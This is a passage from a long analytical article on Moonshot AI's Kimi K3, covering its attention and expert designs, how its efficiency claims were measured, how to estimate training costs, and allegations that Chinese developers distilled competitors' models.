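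Amodei has an obvious commercial interest, and Axios reports that critics accused him of protecting his business from free competition. But his argument doesn't depend on that interest, just as the signatories' argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's chip sales. They disagree mostly about how quickly defenders can respond, which probably differs by field. A software company can use an open model to find a flaw and send out a fix the same day, although many customers will install it late, whereas human immune systems can't be updated that way. Openness could therefore help defenders in computer security and attackers in biology, in which case a single verdict on whether it favours defence would be wrong for one of the two fields.

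The practical proposals differ less than the arguments. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, rejects openness as a goal in itself and proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, and describe how Z.AI's GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to paying users of its service, and to everyone only after the safety evaluations were complete.

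A staged release also serves the developer's commercial interest, because only the developer can sell the model during the weeks when outsiders are testing it. This makes staging easier to adopt than most safety measures, but an announced delay is therefore not evidence of testing. K3's eleven-day delay would count as a safety measure only if Moonshot AI had used it to look for problems and had been prepared to withhold the weights.

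## How developers measure their own efficiency gains

The pricing argument depends on what a developer spends to train a model and what a host spends to run it. Developers say with nearly every release that they have cut one or both, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. Most of the evidence for its claim comes from its own experiments, some on models with less than a hundredth of K3's active parameters, so the company's choice of comparisons matters a good deal.

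### Scaling efficiency

Developers follow a model's progress in training by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not trained on. Lower is better, and each further reduction takes more computing than the one before. Scaling efficiency is the ratio of the computing that two designs need to reach equal loss:

scaling efficiency = compute for the old design ÷ compute for the new design

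With a scaling efficiency of 2.5, a developer needs 40 units of computing for a loss that used to take 100.

To estimate the ratio, developers train a series of small models of each design and fit a curve through the results. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a Moonshot AI paper on one of the parts that later went into K3, has a clear example. L is the loss, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations:

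- standard design: L = 1.891 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁵⁷
- new design: L = 1.870 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁵⁸

At 5.6 petaflop/s-days of compute, the new design reaches a loss of 1.692 and the standard design reaches 1.714. The standard design needs about 7.0 petaflop/s-days to reach 1.692, or about 1.25 times as much compute.

These curves are so flat that a loss only 1.3% lower corresponds to a 20% saving in compute, or a compute ratio of about 1.25. An error of 0.005 in one of the two losses would move that ratio to about 1.19 or 1.32. Extending the curves to large models is even riskier. At 100,000 petaflop/s-days, nearer the scale of a model like K3, the two formulas give a ratio of about 1.5, but they would give 1.2 if both exponents were 0.057, a change only in the third decimal place.

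A model with a good ratio can still take a lot of computing to run. When Moonshot AI designed Kimi K2, it found that doubling the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) lowered the loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. It decided against the extra heads because they would have added a lot of computing for long documents, according to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a set of Chinese reading notes on the K2 report.

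### Why long input is expensive

In standard attention, each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them lists of numbers. To process a new token, the layer multiplies the token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. It needs all the earlier keys and values for this and keeps them in the key-value cache, whose size follows from the model's dimensions:

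cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. The hypothetical 60-layer model from earlier, with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, needs

2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 1,000,000 ≈ 246 GB

for a million tokens. If three layers in four kept a fixed amount of memory instead, only 15 layers would have a growing cache, and the total would drop to about 61 GB. These numbers are an illustration and not K3's own.

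The amount of arithmetic grows even faster with document length than memory use does. Each head makes 1,000 comparisons for token 1,000 and a million for token 1,000,000, so its total for a document is about half the square of the length in tokens. A document ten times as long takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

### Kimi Delta Attention

Three quarters of K3's attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention that replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table of numbers. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), a chip-industry research firm, KDA builds on two earlier designs, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet.

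Linear attention leaves out the step that makes the weights add up to one. Without it, a layer no longer has to keep each key and value separately. It can multiply them together into a small table as each token arrives, add that table to a running total, and multiply the total by any later query. In K3 the running total S is 128 by 128 numbers for each head. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, which works from Moonshot AI's published code, breaks the update for each new token into these steps:

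1. Forget. The layer multiplies each of the table's 128 rows by its own factor between 0 and 1. It computes the factors (α) from the current token.
2. Erase. It looks up what the table now returns for the new token's key k and subtracts some or all of it, depending on a strength β.
3. Write. It adds the new pair of key and value (v), also at strength β.
4. Read. It multiplies the table by the query to get the output.

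As a formula, the first three steps are

Sₜ = (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

Erasing helps when, for example, a program sets x to 5 and later to 8. If both lines produce the same key, plain linear attention adds the values and returns 13 when a later line reads x. KDA with β = 1 removes the 5 before it writes the 8, so it returns 8. Gated DeltaNet can also erase, but it fades the whole table at one rate, while KDA can keep some rows for the length of a document and clear others within a few tokens.

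A fixed-size table can't hold a million tokens exactly. Past 128 tokens, some keys must overlap, and a lookup returns a blend of several values. K3 therefore places one full-attention layer after every three KDA layers and adds another at the end, for a total of 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. The full-attention layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek design that stores one compressed list of numbers per token, shared by all the heads. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that this list has 576 numbers in Kimi Linear, the small model on which Moonshot AI first tried KDA, and K3's configuration file gives the same size.

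### What the KDA experiments measured

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, trained a text-only hybrid model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and compared it with a model that used multi-head latent attention (MLA) in every layer. They report that the hybrid did better on every task they evaluated, with up to 75% less cache and up to six times the decoding throughput (the speed at which a model produces output) at a million tokens. The baseline is fair because MLA already saves memory and both models had the same training recipe.

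Kimi Linear's speed gain over full attention depends heavily on the length of the input. Moonshot AI's project page shows about the same speed for both at 4,000 tokens, so a customer who sends short questions would notice no difference. The page shows a 3.98-fold gain at 128,000 tokens, and at a million tokens the time per output token falls by a factor of 6.3.

Some of the tests isolate single parts of the design. On small synthetic tasks, such as reversing a sequence or recalling the value paired with one of many keys, KDA matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Since the main difference between them is the separate rate for each row, the comparison is close to an ablation, a test that removes or replaces one component and leaves the rest alone. The three-to-one ratio also came from experiments, according to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable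 and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) lists different ratios for other developers' models, with seven linear layers to one full layer in Ring-2.5-1T, and five layers that look back only over a short window to one full layer in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash.

K3's memory saving can be calculated from its configuration file. An MLA layer stores 1,152 bytes per token, so the 24 MLA layers store 27,648 bytes per token. The 69 KDA layers take about 232 megabytes per request, regardless of input length. The table compares this with a hypothetical K3 with MLA in all 93 layers.

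| Input in tokens | K3 | All layers MLA | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 GB | 0.11 GB | none |
| 10,000 | 0.51 GB | 1.07 GB | 2.1 times |
| 100,000 | 3.0 GB | 10.7 GB | 3.6 times |
| 1,048,576 | 29.2 GB | 112.3 GB | 3.8 times |

Below about 2,900 tokens, K3 uses more memory than the design it replaced. This threshold rises to about 5,700 tokens in software that stores the KDA tables at 32 bits, as the popular vLLM does.

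Developers can make such a saving look much larger by choosing an older baseline. Ordinary attention with K3's 96 heads would store 49,152 bytes per token in each layer, and K3's growing cache is 165 times smaller than that. Most of the reduction comes from MLA, which DeepSeek invented. Comparisons between different models are even harder to interpret. *Prefill-as-a-Service* finds that at 32,000 tokens MiMo-V2-Flash produces cache at a thirteenth of the rate of MiniMax-M2.5, a model from another Chinese developer, but the two models also differ outside their attention layers.

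The sixfold speed gain probably doesn't carry over to K3 in full. Generation speed usually depends on how many bytes of active weights and cache the chips must read for each new token. K3 has 104 billion active parameters at roughly half a byte each, or 52 GB. For a single user with a million tokens of input, the chips would read about 81 GB per token, against 164 GB with MLA throughout, so the gain would be about twofold. Kimi Linear has only 3 billion active parameters, so nearly all the bytes read come from its cache. Hosts that serve many users at once may gain more, because they share some of the weight reads across users and a smaller cache lets them fit more users on a machine.

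Moonshot AI also changed KDA in K3 to suit the hardware. In Kimi Linear, a forgetting factor could fall almost to zero in one step, which forced part of the calculation onto the slower units of the chip. Moonshot AI set a minimum of about 0.0067 for the factor, which keeps every intermediate number within the range of a 16-bit format and allows the whole calculation to run on the fast matrix units. On an Nvidia H100, those units are about 15 times as fast as the general-purpose ones. The number of operations hardly changes, so a developer would see a gain in scaling efficiency only by measuring compute in chip-hours rather than operations.

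### Sparse attention

DeepSeek took another approach to long input. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small extra network called the indexer quickly scores every earlier token, and the main attention calculation then reads only the highest-scoring ones. Moonshot AI has also adopted the method in K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the model keeps K3's 69 KDA layers but uses sparse attention in the other 24, where each query reads at most 2,048 positions.

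At a million tokens, those layers read one position in 512. For each new token, the chips fetch about 57 megabytes of cache instead of 29 gigabytes, plus the data the indexer uses for scoring. But all 29 gigabytes must stay in memory, because the indexer may skip a token now and select it at the next step. *Prefill-as-a-Service* also notes that sparse attention reduces computation but the cache still grows with the input, whereas linear attention limits both.

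KDA overwrites old information, and later KDA layers cannot recover it once it has faded. Sparse attention keeps all the information in storage but can overlook a passage that matters. Combining them, as K3.1 Pro does, seems sensible, since the 24 full-attention layers were the part of K3 whose computation still grew with the square of the input length. *DeepSeek V4* describes another approach, which first compresses the cache along the length of the text and then applies sparse attention to the compressed version.

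Both methods require extra work in the hosts' software. Many requests to a host begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, and hosts normally reuse the cache for that text. KDA overwrites its table as it processes text, so a host can't simply cut the table back to the point where two requests diverge. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving software SGLang, had to rebuild this kind of reuse for K3 with help from Moonshot AI and Nvidia.

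### Fewer tokens for images and video

Developers can also shorten the input. Neighbouring patches of an image often show similar content, so many models merge them before the language model processes them. An image of 896 by 896 pixels contains 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. If the projector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, the language model receives 1,024 tokens.

Video can also be compressed across time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Omni represents two frames with the tokens of one. This would cut the earlier hour of video from 1.38 million tokens to about 691,000, which fits in a million-token window. At K3's 27,648 bytes per token, the cache would be 19 gigabytes smaller. The reduction is larger in the full-attention layers, where half as many tokens need only a quarter of the comparisons.

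Uniform merging uses as many tokens for a still shot as for a car chase of the same length. LLaVA-OneVision-2, an open vision-language model, instead uses frames selectively. A model that kept one frame in five on average would need about 276,000 tokens for the same hour of video, and could use more of them where the picture changes. But if a detail appears only in a skipped frame, such as a number that flashes up on a screen, the model loses it entirely, whereas merging would blur it.

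Prices and speeds per token don't reflect these savings. If a developer halves the number of tokens in an image, the customer pays half as much for that image at the same price per token, so a competitor with a lower price per token may still charge more per image. To judge whether the compression reduces accuracy, a developer has to train the same model with and without it and compare the scores on images and video. The KDA results above can't replace that comparison because they come from a text-only model.

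Moonshot AI reports a different kind of saving for K3, which came from skipping a preparatory stage of training. Developers usually start with a vision encoder that has already learned to match images with captions. Moonshot AI instead trained K3's encoder from scratch, as part of the language model's training, and found that it did equally well on vision tests. It also found that starting with a pretrained encoder made training less stable. The saving in compute can't be large, because the encoder is such a small part of K3.

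### Attention Residuals

KDA saves memory and time on long input. Attention Residuals are meant to make training more efficient by changing how information passes from one layer to the next.

In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer works from that total. Every output has the same weight in the sum. By K3's last layers the total contains dozens of earlier outputs, and anything one early layer contributed is a small part of it. Later layers learn to produce larger and larger outputs to have any effect. Attention Residuals replace the plain sum with a weighted average:

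hₗ = α₀ v₀ + α₁ v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁ vₗ₋₁

Here hₗ is the input to layer l, v₀ is the original token, and the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers. Each layer scales the earlier outputs to a common size, then multiplies each one by a single learned list of numbers. The results determine the weights α, which add up to one. The weights therefore vary with the text, and a late layer can draw on an early one directly.

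Keeping every layer's output takes a lot of memory when a developer spreads a model over many chips. *Attention Residuals* therefore also describes a block version. It adds up the outputs within a group of layers as before and applies the weighted average only between groups. K3 has seven groups of twelve layers and one of nine, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

The ratio of 1.25 belongs to this block version. Moonshot AI trained models of five sizes, with 194 to 528 million active parameters, on 39 to 119 billion tokens. Standard residual connections were the baseline. It tuned the training settings for the baseline and used them for all versions, which if anything favours the baseline. The new design had the lower loss at every size. The paper also contains proper ablations on one of these models:

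| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard residual connections | 1.766 |
| Full Attention Residuals | 1.737 |
| The same, with weights that ignore the text | 1.749 |
| The same, without scaling to a common size | 1.743 |
| Access only to the last eight outputs and the original token | 1.764 |
| Block version, four layers to a block | 1.746 |

Access to distant earlier layers evidently matters, since access to recent layers alone brings almost no improvement. The case for letting the weights depend on the text is weaker than the paper suggests. Weights that ignore the text still deliver more than half of the total improvement (0.017 of 0.029). DenseFormer, an older method that also uses fixed weights, did no better than the baseline, so design details other than text dependence must explain part of the gain.

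Moonshot AI then trained a 48-billion-parameter model of the Kimi Linear type on 1.4 trillion tokens, once with block Attention Residuals and once without. The version with Attention Residuals scored higher on 14 of 15 text benchmarks and tied on the other. Most gains were one to three points. The largest was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the score rose from 36.9 to 44.4. That test has only 198 questions, so the rise is about 15 more correct answers. Luck could account for some of them, so the consistency across 15 tests is better evidence than any single score.

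The extra calculations add less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to the time a user waits. After accounting for the added training time, the net efficiency gain in training is about 1.2 times. This would save more than $30 million on a $200 million training run, but only if the ratio from models with half a billion active parameters holds for one with 104 billion.

### Sixteen experts out of 896

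K3 also has more experts than K2 and uses a smaller share of them. In each layer, K3's router picks the 16 highest-scoring experts out of 896, compared with 8 out of 384 in K2. Sparsity, which developers define as the total number of experts divided by the number in use, rose from 48 to 56.

The K2 report compares the compute needed at different sparsity levels. According to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2*, a model with sparsity 48 reached a loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less compute than one with sparsity 8, 1.39 times less than one with sparsity 16, and 1.15 times less than one with sparsity 32. The returns shrink quickly, and if the trend continued, going from 48 to 56 would reduce compute by only about another 5%.

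Increasing sparsity further creates problems. The experts are spread across many chips, and each token has to be sent to the ones it needs. K3 reduces this traffic by compressing each token's list of numbers from 7,168 to 3,584 before the routed experts process it. The router can also come to favor some experts, because those that receive many tokens early on learn faster and then attract still more, while others get none and stop learning. To prevent this, DeepSeek raised or lowered each expert's score by a small fixed amount after every training step. With 896 experts, that correction is either too slow or overshoots, so Moonshot AI calculates from each batch how far to move every score so that all experts get about the same number of tokens. This method, called quantile balancing, keeps the chips evenly busy and makes such high sparsity workable, but its benefit is hard to express as a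 separate ratio.

### The 2.5-fold claim

In its announcement and the abstract of its technical report, Moonshot AI credits its headline 2.5-fold gain over K2 to the combination of KDA, Attention Residuals, the new expert layers and "refined training and data recipes". *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* likewise attributes part of the gain to training rather than architecture. K2, the baseline, is a text-only model from July 2025 with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025).

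The published tests of single components account for only part of the total gain. If the gains multiply, which they may not, 1.25 from Attention Residuals and 1.05 from higher sparsity make about 1.3. That leaves a factor of 1.9 for KDA, the rest of the expert design, the training method and the data. KDA is mainly meant to process long inputs more efficiently, so much of this factor may well come from training and data.

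Differences in training data also make equal loss harder to interpret. A model does better on unseen text that resembles its training text, so a developer who improves the data and then measures loss on similar text will record a gain that might not appear on different text. Comparisons of architectures avoid this problem by keeping the data fixed, as the Attention Residuals experiments did, but comparisons of whole recipes can't, because the data is part of what changed. The 2.5 figure means little unless both recipes are tested on the same text, preferably text that neither data team had in mind.

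The effect on competition depends on which part of the gain rivals can copy. Moonshot AI published the KDA code and the software for distributing experts across chips under permissive licences, so even the large hosts that need its permission to sell K3 can build these parts into their own models. Moonshot AI kept the training data. If most of the 2.5 comes from data, K3's release lets rivals copy much less of the company's lead than the full 2.5.

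Readers can also easily mistake the claim for one about running costs. Moonshot AI used its better recipe to make K3 stronger than K2 rather than cheaper to run. K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters, so each token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic, at least for short input.

### What outsiders can check

Downloaded weights settle some of these claims within minutes and others not at all. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

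| Claim | What a check requires |
|---|---|
| Cache per token | The configuration file and a calculator |
| Speed at a given input length | The weights and a suitable server |
| Speed gain over full attention | The same, plus an untrained K3 with MLA in every layer |
| Gain from Attention Residuals in small models | Published code, ordinary text and some weeks of chip time |
| 2.5-fold gain over K2 | Both recipes, both sets of data and many training runs |

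An untrained copy of a model is enough to test speed, because the chips perform the same multiplications whatever values the weights have. Nobody outside Moonshot AI has a trained K3 with full attention throughout, but anyone with the machines could build an untrained one and time it, though it would be useless for testing quality. Speed tests still need a careful description of the set-up, because serving software alone can change the result on the same weights. LMSYS got about 113 tokens a second from K3 for a single user, and about 423, or 3.7 times as many, after adding a small model that guesses several tokens ahead for K3 to confirm.

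Testing a claim about training efficiency requires training models with and without the technique. Switching off Attention Residuals in the finished K3 would ruin its output, because the other weights have adapted to them, and would not show how good a K3 trained without them would have been. Outsiders can repeat the small experiments, though. At 40% of its top speed, one H100 chip would finish a run of 5.6 petaflop/s-days in about two weeks, which a university group could manage. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), a follow-up, proposes a modified version and compares designs in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. Memory limits already kept the full version out of its largest experiment.

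Others have rebuilt the whole architecture at a small scale. *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* follows the technical report and can run a model of 20 million parameters on a laptop, but its developer excludes training on a large cluster. Such a rebuild can show that the published description is complete enough to produce a working model. K3 is 140,000 times larger than the laptop model, and only a few companies could test the 2.5-fold claim at that size. Most of them are competitors with little reason to spend the money.

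## Checking the cost of training

Moonshot AI's 2.5-fold gain is a comparison between two of its own training recipes and doesn't include the cost of either. An outsider can estimate the cost of a training run from a few published numbers, and can often tell whether a developer's figure is believable. The estimate covers only the final run. Much of the argument about cheap Chinese models comes from comparing the cost of one company's final run with another's whole budget.

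### From tokens to dollars

The usual estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. Two are the multiplication and addition that each weight takes part in when the model processes the token. The other four come from working backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calls this rule a standard approximation. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add little work when the training texts are a few thousand tokens long but a lot when they are a million.

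Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task and learns from their scores, takes more computation per token than ordinary training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 2 operations per active parameter for the forward pass that generates the attempt, 2 for the forward pass in which a reference copy of the model reads it, and 6 for training on it, for a total of 10. Generation also uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training, so the cost rises faster than the operation count.

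Two more steps give the price:

- chip-hours = compute ÷ (the chip's top speed per second × utilisation × 3,600)
- cost = chip-hours × hourly rent

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves. It is never close to 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek released V3, a text-only model, in December 2024 and published all the numbers the method needs: 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that time would cost $5.576 million, which many later headlines reported as "$5.6 million".

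Of those hours, 2.664 million went into pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from the 14.8 trillion tokens. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's more detailed figures of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. These agree with each other and with the total, since 14.8 × 180,000 is 2.664 million. Consistent numbers can still be false, so the next step is to see whether the chips could have done the work in that time:

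- compute: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations
- time: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds
- speed achieved: about 343 trillion operations a second per chip
- top speed of an H800 at 16 bits: about 989 trillion
- utilisation: 343 ÷ 989 ≈ 35%

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, for which the chip's top speed is twice as high, so it used about 17% of that speed. Both figures are unremarkable. If DeepSeek had claimed 500,000 chip-hours, its chips would have had to run at 92% of even the 8-bit top speed, which is not credible.

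Other text-only models with published chip-hours give similar results. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports 30.84 million H100 hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million H200 hours for the Swiss model Apertus-70B. All three chips have the same top 16-bit speed.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute | Chip-hours | Utilisation at 16 bits |
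|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 35% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | 29% |

DeepSeek got about as much computation from each chip-hour as Meta did. DeepSeek's training run was shorter because V3 uses a small part of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 is a dense model, which uses all of its parameters.

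*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimated the training at 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million hours, 10% below DeepSeek's figure, using its own scaling formulas. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is only about half of DeepSeek's because it assumed a rent of about $1.16 an hour. The hours are more reliable than the dollar costs, which also depend on assumed rents.

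This check can rule out a figure that is much too low, and DeepSeek's published figure of 2.788 million GPU hours looks ordinary. That does not prove the figure is correct. A run with twice as many hours would imply 17% utilisation at 16 bits, which is poor but possible. The check also relies on DeepSeek's own token count.

### What $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek itself warned in the V3 report that the costs "only include the official training" and not the earlier research and experiments. The figure excludes:

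- small trial models, failed runs and designs that DeepSeek abandoned
- salaries
- buying, cleaning and generating training data
- the purchase of the chips, including the time they stood idle or did other work

The cost of training depends most on whether it includes buying the chips. If each of the 2,048 chips cost $30,000 with its share of the server, DeepSeek had to spend $61 million before it could start. The run used the chips for about 57 days, or 4% of a four-year working life, which accounts for $2.4 million of the purchase price. Electricity, buildings and staff add to that. A rent of $2 an hour for each chip, or $5.6 million in total, is therefore a reasonable charge for the run, but a competitor couldn't build the same cluster for that amount.

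Outside estimates of the wider spending vary with what they include. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thought experiments before the final run probably took two to four times as much compute as the run itself. At DeepSeek's rental rate, that would add $11 million to $22 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. The German news report *DeepSeek*, from heise, also describes access to tens of thousands of chips and says the $5.6 million was probably a small part of the total cost.

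The largest of these numbers is almost 300 times the smallest, but they can all be right. The $1.6 billion would have bought machines that were also used to serve customers, train other models and run the hedge fund's trading software. The relevant number depends on the question. A company that already has a cluster, a team and a tested recipe can train another V3 for roughly $5.6 million. A start-up needs hundreds of millions to reach that position, so V3's training cost is a poor guide to how easy it is to enter the market.

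### The cost of R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek published the cost in *Nature* that September: 101,000 H800 hours for an experimental version called R1-Zero, 5,000 for generating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. At $2 an hour, the 147,000 hours cost $294,000.

This price covers only the extra training. Anyone starting from scratch would have to train V3 first, which brings the total for the two runs to $5.87 million, with the same omissions. The price of the extra training is plausible for its time. MiniMax trained its text-only M1 with three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives the cost as $0.53 million.

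Developers have since expanded this stage, which the rule of six estimates poorly. OpenAI's text-only gpt-oss-120b has about 5 billion active parameters and took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, according to the same guide. If OpenAI had used all those hours for ordinary training, with as much computation per hour as V3, it could have trained the model on 86 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as V3. More likely, OpenAI used a large part of the hours for reinforcement learning, and training a model with so few active parameters also uses chips less efficiently. An outsider who knew only the model's size and assumed 15 trillion tokens and V3's speed would have estimated about 365,000 hours, a sixth of the real figure.

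### Estimates for 2026 models

An outsider can use V3's training speed and chip rental price to estimate the cost of training a model on a trillion tokens if its active parameter count is public. Rental prices are still close to what DeepSeek assumed. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) also used $2.00, which it described as close to the median on-demand price in 2026 for its type of chip.

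| Model | Active parameters | Chip-hours per trillion tokens | Cost per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 156,000 | $0.31 million |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 204,000 | $0.41 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 238,000 | $0.48 million |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 506,000 | $1.01 million |

The estimate for K2 is the easiest to complete. Pretraining on the 15.5 trillion tokens reported in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) would have cost about $4.8 million. According to AgentWiki, its multimodal successor K2.5 was trained on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. That training cost about $4.7 million, but Moonshot AI started K2.5 from K2's weights, so the full cost of pretraining K2.5 is closer to $9.5 million. Developers often build one model on another, and an estimate for the newest model is too low if it leaves out the earlier ones.

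The main uncertainty in K3's training cost is the number of tokens. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot AI's enterprise business, told reporters that a new training method gets the results of 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion, but he didn't say that K3 was trained on 20 trillion. Pretraining would have cost about $20 million with 20 trillion tokens, $16 million with the 15.5 trillion used for K2, and $40 million with 40 trillion.

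The estimates also depend on the hardware, which is uncertain. Two days after K3's launch, Fortune reported that Moonshot AI, a Huawei partner, hadn't said which chips it had used. US officials then accused the company of using Nvidia chips that export controls forbid it to have, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). If K3's chips delivered half as much work per dollar as V3's, every estimate above would double.

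Reinforcement learning adds to the cost of pretraining. Moonshot AI trained nine teacher models for K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and combined them into one. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds that training and evaluation used 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines in which the model could try out its actions. The number of tokens can't be calculated from the number of sandboxes, so reinforcement learning could have cost anywhere from a few million dollars to more than pretraining.

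Researchers who compare other 2026 models run into the same gaps. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, plots the model's compute against that of competitors. It had to assume that Qwen3.5 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba had reported for the older Qwen3. It also leaves reinforcement learning out of its own model's total. Developers could close most of these gaps in two lines of a model card. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which scores developers on disclosure, asks for total compute across all training stages to one significant figure, and for the type and number of chips.

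### Do Chinese models cost a tenth as much?

Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, reports a UBS estimate that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. An early version of this claim rested on a comparison of DeepSeek's V3 with Llama 3.1. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* noted at the time that V3 took less than a tenth of the chip-hours to train and beat Llama 3.1, the larger model, on important benchmarks.

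That comparison is correct, but it is between a sparse design and a dense one, and American developers use sparse designs too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, a quarter fewer than V3. This shows that a low figure doesn't require an explanation specific to China. It doesn't show that American developers need fewer GPU-hours in general, because OpenAI released its model eight months after V3 and had time to learn from V3, among other things.

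Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost between a ninth and a quarter as much. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had trained Sonnet most of a year earlier, when training a model of the same ability cost more, and because Sonnet could also read images.

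Li's reasons don't add up to a factor of ten either. Some Chinese models activate up to about 10% of their parameters for each task, against an estimated 15% to 30% for some American ones. For models of equal total size, that saves a factor of 1.5 to 3 or a little more. But Muse Spark Open activates 5% and gpt-oss-120b 4%, about the same as K3. Li also cites chip utilisation above 70% at leading Chinese providers, against 40% to 50% in the industry. The Chinese figure is for serving customers, and V3's training run achieved only half of it. Cheap electricity and smaller models would have to account for the rest. K3 is not a smaller model, and it costs 2.5 times as much to train as Muse Spark Open on the same number of tokens.

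The most important comparison in 2026 is between K3 and Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can check it, because neither company publishes its model's active parameters or training tokens. If K3's pretraining cost $20 million to $40 million, the claim that it cost "a tenth" as much would be true if theirs cost $200 million to $400 million, which is possible. The fairest reading is that the claim was accurate for one pair of models in 2024 and that people have since used it as a slogan.

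### How distillation moves costs

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, could make a Chinese model cheap to train in a way that isn't visible in the chip-hours. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. Developers routinely do this with their own models, as Moonshot AI did with K3's nine teacher models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

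Suppose a developer collects 23 million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a competitor's model, at $25 per million tokens. The 46 billion tokens cost $1.15 million. Training a model of K3's size on them once takes about 23,000 chip-hours, or $47,000, and adds only about 0.2% to a run of 20 trillion tokens. The competitor may have spent many millions on experts, experiments and reinforcement learning to make its model give such answers. The developer skips much of that work and pays the competitor at most the price of the tokens.

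A model can learn from 46 billion tokens of good answers only if it has first learned language, facts and code from trillions of other tokens, so a developer that uses distillation still has to pay for that pretraining. Distillation therefore mainly reduces the research and data costs that the $5.6 million figure excludes.

### Allegations and replies

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was covertly extracting data from OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI Accuses DeepSeek of "Free-Riding" on US AI Innovation Through Model Distillation* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

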